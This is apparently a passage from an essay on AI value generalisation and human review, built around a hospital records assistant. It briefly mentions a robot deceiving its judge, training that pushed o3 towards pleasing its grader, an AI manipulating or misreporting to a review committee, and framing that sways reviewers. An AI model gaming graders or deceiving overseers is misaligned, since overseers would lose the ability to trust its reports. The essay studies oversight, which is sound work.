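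Armstrong (2026) reports in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* that an algorithm called ACE separated "darkness" from "tankiness" in a recreation of the tank fable. He cautions that an image model that had seen enough tanks elsewhere could probably pass the same test without detecting any ambiguity. Passing would then show only that the test was no longer new to the model.

### Staying close to approved cases

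A learner can also avoid unclear cases instead of asking about them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's example is a robot that must make a burrito after seeing only good ones. A burrito containing botulinum toxin might satisfy the robot's idea of a burrito, and its designers can't think of every poison in advance. Yudkowsky hoped that a conservative concept, which covers only a narrow region around the approved examples, would lead the robot to make only burritos much like those it had seen.

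In the hospital example, a conservative assistant would disclose a record only if the patient had consented and a genuine form was on file. It would refer every other request to the staff, including those where the patient had consented by telephone. Goodman's theory of entrenchment did not allow the assistant to project any further than this either.

Christiano (2016) doubted that conservative concepts need separate research. Suppose training rewards the robot for whatever a capable judge would accept as a burrito. If the robot can learn what is definitely a burrito, it will make those because they are sure to earn the reward. Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that the robot could not take over or deceive with an unfamiliar poison. Christiano replied that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the robot. If the judge evaluates 1% of the burritos, it can use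 50 times as much computation on each one as the robot did and still use half as much in total. He admitted that he did not yet have a strategy that would let the judge win, and called finding one the biggest open problem in his approach. In experiments, later training moved o3 towards pleasing its grader, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's worry.

Neither of them explains in what respects a new case has to be close to the old ones. An assistant has to know which differences matter, because every request concerns a new date and usually a new patient, and an assistant that insisted on an exact match would approve nothing.

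Holding back can also be dangerous. The unconscious patient whose surgeon needs a list of allergies could die while the assistant waits for a reply. In many ordinary tasks, though, caution seems to reduce helpfulness only slightly. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes a test of 12 language models using software tools in 144 simulated tasks. Instructions on when to abandon a task raised the models' average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness score by only 0.03. Plaut notes that the instructions may have worked partly by reminding the models about safety.

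### Learners that ask for help

Plaut's example of an unclear case is a robot that has learned to make coffee on uncluttered surfaces and then finds a vase in its way. The robot can't tell from its training whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Plaut argues that nobody can cover every such case in training or watch every robot all the time, so robots should recognise unfamiliar situations and ask a human.

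Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that asking for help can work even when some errors are permanent. Without help, an agent may have to choose between an action that leads to high rewards forever and one that leads to none, and it can't find out which is which until it is too late. The researchers therefore give the agent a mentor. At each step, the agent can act by itself or ask the mentor, who then shows what he or she would do.

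Let R(T) be the agent's regret, meaning how much less reward it expects to earn in T steps than the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Let Q(T) be the expected number of questions. Plaut and his colleagues construct an agent for which, as T grows:

R(T)/T → 0 and Q(T)/T → 0

On average, then, the agent comes to do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

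The proof assumes local generalisation, which means that lessons from one situation apply to similar ones, but less reliably the less similar they are. It also assumes that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. Suppose the risk of cancer rises sharply once a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 mm. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm should then count as very different, but a measure based on size would treat them as nearly identical. Similarly, if a forged form matched a genuine one in almost every recorded respect, the assistant would find nothing unfamiliar and would not ask. The theorem therefore shows what an agent could achieve if it measured similarity correctly, but not how to make an agent do so.

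The guarantee also compares the agent only with its mentor. If the mentor approves convincing forgeries, the agent can satisfy the guarantee by approving them too.

Progress may be slow too. Plaut and his colleagues prove a limit on R(T) that grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions in which situations can differ. With one dimension, the limit on average regret halves when T becomes 16 times as large. With 20 dimensions, one for each fact in the hospital's record of a request, T has to become more than four trillion times as large for the same halving. This is a worst case, and a real agent might learn much faster.

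Experiments with CoinRun suggest that detecting the unfamiliar is hard even in a simple game. Plaut and other researchers took an agent that had learned to run to the right-hand wall and let it ask an expert for help when the coin was somewhere else. Some sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random, perhaps because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtle change. Asking whenever the agent had no strongly preferred action worked better. Asking with a fixed probability at every step also worked, because help became more likely the longer a level went on, but this method depends on the fact that running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. In an earlier version of the experiment, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) found that the agent began to ask repeatedly only after it had gone wrong, as if an assistant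 called a clerk after releasing the record.

### Armstrong's three stages

Armstrong divides the problem into three stages. The system has to recognise that a case is new in a way that matters to human values, work out which features should decide the case, and then reach a verdict and keep improving it using criticism and outside feedback.

A request for a patient's genome is new in a way that matters, unlike a request that is new only because the hospital has redesigned its letterhead. A system that managed only the first stage could stop at the genome request, which would already prevent some errors. One that also managed the second could ask whether the patient's consent is enough when the file reveals her grandchildren's risk of disease, which is a much better question than "May I release this file?"

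Armstrong wants systems that eventually need little human help to extend value judgments to new cases. He thinks most current systems rely on naive generalisation, which applies existing categories to new cases, like the image classifier that took snow for a sign of a wolf. In guided generalisation, people keep correcting the system, so the judgment comes from them. In explicit generalisation, the system can extend human concepts by itself, and human advice is helpful but not essential. He regards guided generalisation as unreliable because even a long series of corrections may not teach the system to judge correctly without them.

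The contrast between guided and explicit systems is probably too sharp. Claude behaved better in its own dilemmas after it was trained on advice to users about theirs, so human guidance can carry over to quite different cases. A system that asked well-chosen questions and learned from the answers would also fall between the two kinds. Armstrong accepts that treating all these abilities as one skill and aiming for it directly is a judgment call, and says the best test is to try. He expects success to make AI systems more capable in general, which he considers a danger.

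### Whether people will still be needed

Jain and colleagues expect that even very capable systems will have to consult people about completely new situations. Human values keep changing, and the researchers consider people "definitionally more accurate" than any machine on questions about human preferences.

In an online discussion of *Human-AI Complementarity*, a critic objected that people often answer differently in different contexts and sometimes reject their own earlier answers. Sophie Bridgers, replying for the research team, agreed that people can misreport their values, but said the team meant only that people are the source of information about what they value. The critic accepted this. But he added that a committee reviewing an AI system's proposals is a physical system, so a good enough AI system could predict its verdict, and the committee would not need to meet if the prediction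 was accurate. Bridgers asked how anyone would know the prediction was accurate.

The asking rule supports the critic, as long as his condition holds. With the figures in the hospital example, asking stops being worthwhile once the chance of a wrong prediction falls below 0.1%. The staff could test for this by comparing predictions with real verdicts. If predictions failed once in 1,000 cases, the chance of n correct ones in a row would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n is about 3,000. So 3,000 matches in a row would be good evidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and the staff could then review far fewer requests. Bridgers allows for this, though she would keep checking because values change.

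However, the 3,000 test cases must be of the same kind as those the system will predict. A perfect record on ordinary requests is little evidence of how well the system will predict judgments about forged forms or genomes, and nobody can have a record on a kind of case that has never arisen. Bridgers's question is therefore hardest to answer for the cases where her team most wants people involved.

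The fact that values belong to people by definition doesn't mean that a system has to consult them every time. People are the authorities on which foods they enjoy, but a woman's husband can often order for her correctly without asking.

The critic also treats the committee only as a source of information. In cases that have no settled answer until people decide, the committee's verdict counts because the committee reached it, so even a correct prediction of that verdict can't replace it.

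They also disagree about safety. The critic argues that an AI system could manipulate real people when they meet, but would have no such opportunity if it only predicted their verdict internally. Bridgers answers that a system able to predict people perfectly might also learn to deceive them, and that handing over all control is risky too. Both dangers seem real. The danger of manipulation is a reason to protect the committee, but without real verdicts no one outside the system could tell whether it was reporting its predictions honestly.

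### How review goes wrong

As Carlsmith warned, the way a system describes a case can determine the answer it gets. A clerk is likely to say yes to "The signed form is on file. Shall I release the record?" and to hesitate at "This signature doesn't match last year's. Shall I release the record?" Both descriptions may be true of the same request. Even without meaning to mislead anyone, an assistant that relies on forms will tend to give the first description because it doesn't regard the signature as important.

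Jain and colleagues tested several ways of showing raters an AI system's findings on the sentences it was least confident about. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts did worse than unaided raters on the sentences it had got wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations it had found did better than unaided raters when the system was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong. This suggests showing the clerk both signatures and leaving out the assistant's opinion. But once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them significantly, and the fullest version, which included the system's verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate than they were without help.

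Reviewers may also defer to a machine when they should admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gave 314 people six hard questions about films and let them decline to answer. People declined 36% of the time without access to an AI tool and 6% of the time with it. The effect persisted when the advice was wrong and when people had an incentive to be accurate. Film trivia is very different from medical records, but the same tendency would do the most harm with a new type of case, where a clerk may be as unsure as the assistant and the best answer may be to refer the request to someone else.

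A good flag also helps tired reviewers stay attentive, a benefit the cost calculation leaves out. A clerk who reads all 10,000 requests finds a mistake in one out of every hundred and may soon start approving them without much thought. The assistant is wrong on nearly half of the 200 flagged requests, so a clerk who reads only those has a reason to pay attention. If the flag is poor, the clerk will keep finding nothing wrong and learn to ignore it.

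### Evidence that review works

People often respond to doubts about an AI system by saying that a human checks its work. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, treats this as one more projection, which needs evidence of its own. His main principle is that we can have good grounds, or warrant, for each of two inferences without having warrant for the chain that joins them:

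Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are the inferences, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means making the first and then the second. Suppose one study finds that the assistant is wrong about 1% of requests, and another finds that clerks catch 90% of errors. These findings don't establish that only 0.1% of the final verdicts will be wrong, because the clerks in the second study may have worked at a quieter hospital, or checked for misspelt names but not forged signatures.

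Reynolds proposes auditing each link in such an argument. The auditor writes down what each study tested, on which cases, under what conditions, with what measure of success and over what period. If one study doesn't end where the next begins, the argument needs further evidence to connect them.

His main example is an AI system that drafts legal memos. Suppose it answers 90% of test questions correctly when it has the relevant materials, and lawyers catch 99% of the citations it invents. Suppose also that 20% of its memos omit a court decision that should settle the matter, and the lawyers' procedure doesn't include looking for omissions. A fifth of the finished memos are then defective, even though the 90% and 99% figures are accurate.

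An argument can fail even if the studies match perfectly. Reviewers might catch 90% of errors on average across several systems. But if the best systems mostly leave things out and the worst mostly invent citations, which are easier to spot than omissions, that average will overstate how much review helps with the best systems, the ones a firm is most likely to buy.

Reynolds also invents results for a law firm's trial to show how the audit would work. For one type of employment question, review reduces the number of memos with serious defects from 38 out of 200 to one. For another type, it reduces the number from 52 to 18. The lawyers follow the same procedure for both, but it removes 97% of the defective memos for the first type and 65% for the second. Evidence about the first type would have been a poor guide to the second, although both concern employment law.

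The assumption that the hospital's clerks err once in 1,000 requests may also not hold for the flagged requests if it comes from ordinary ones, since the flagged requests are likely to be harder. Jain and colleagues' raters did worse on the sentences the system was unsure about than on the whole set. If the clerks got 20% of the flagged requests wrong, the cost of using the flag would rise from about 10,400 to 50,200.

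The hospital could find out by measuring the clerks' error rate on flagged requests. It could slip forgeries of varying quality into the clerks' normal work, with the assistant's messages worded as they would be in real use, and count how many the clerks catch. It would have to repeat the test whenever it updated the assistant, because a new version might make mistakes that the clerks had never learned to look for.
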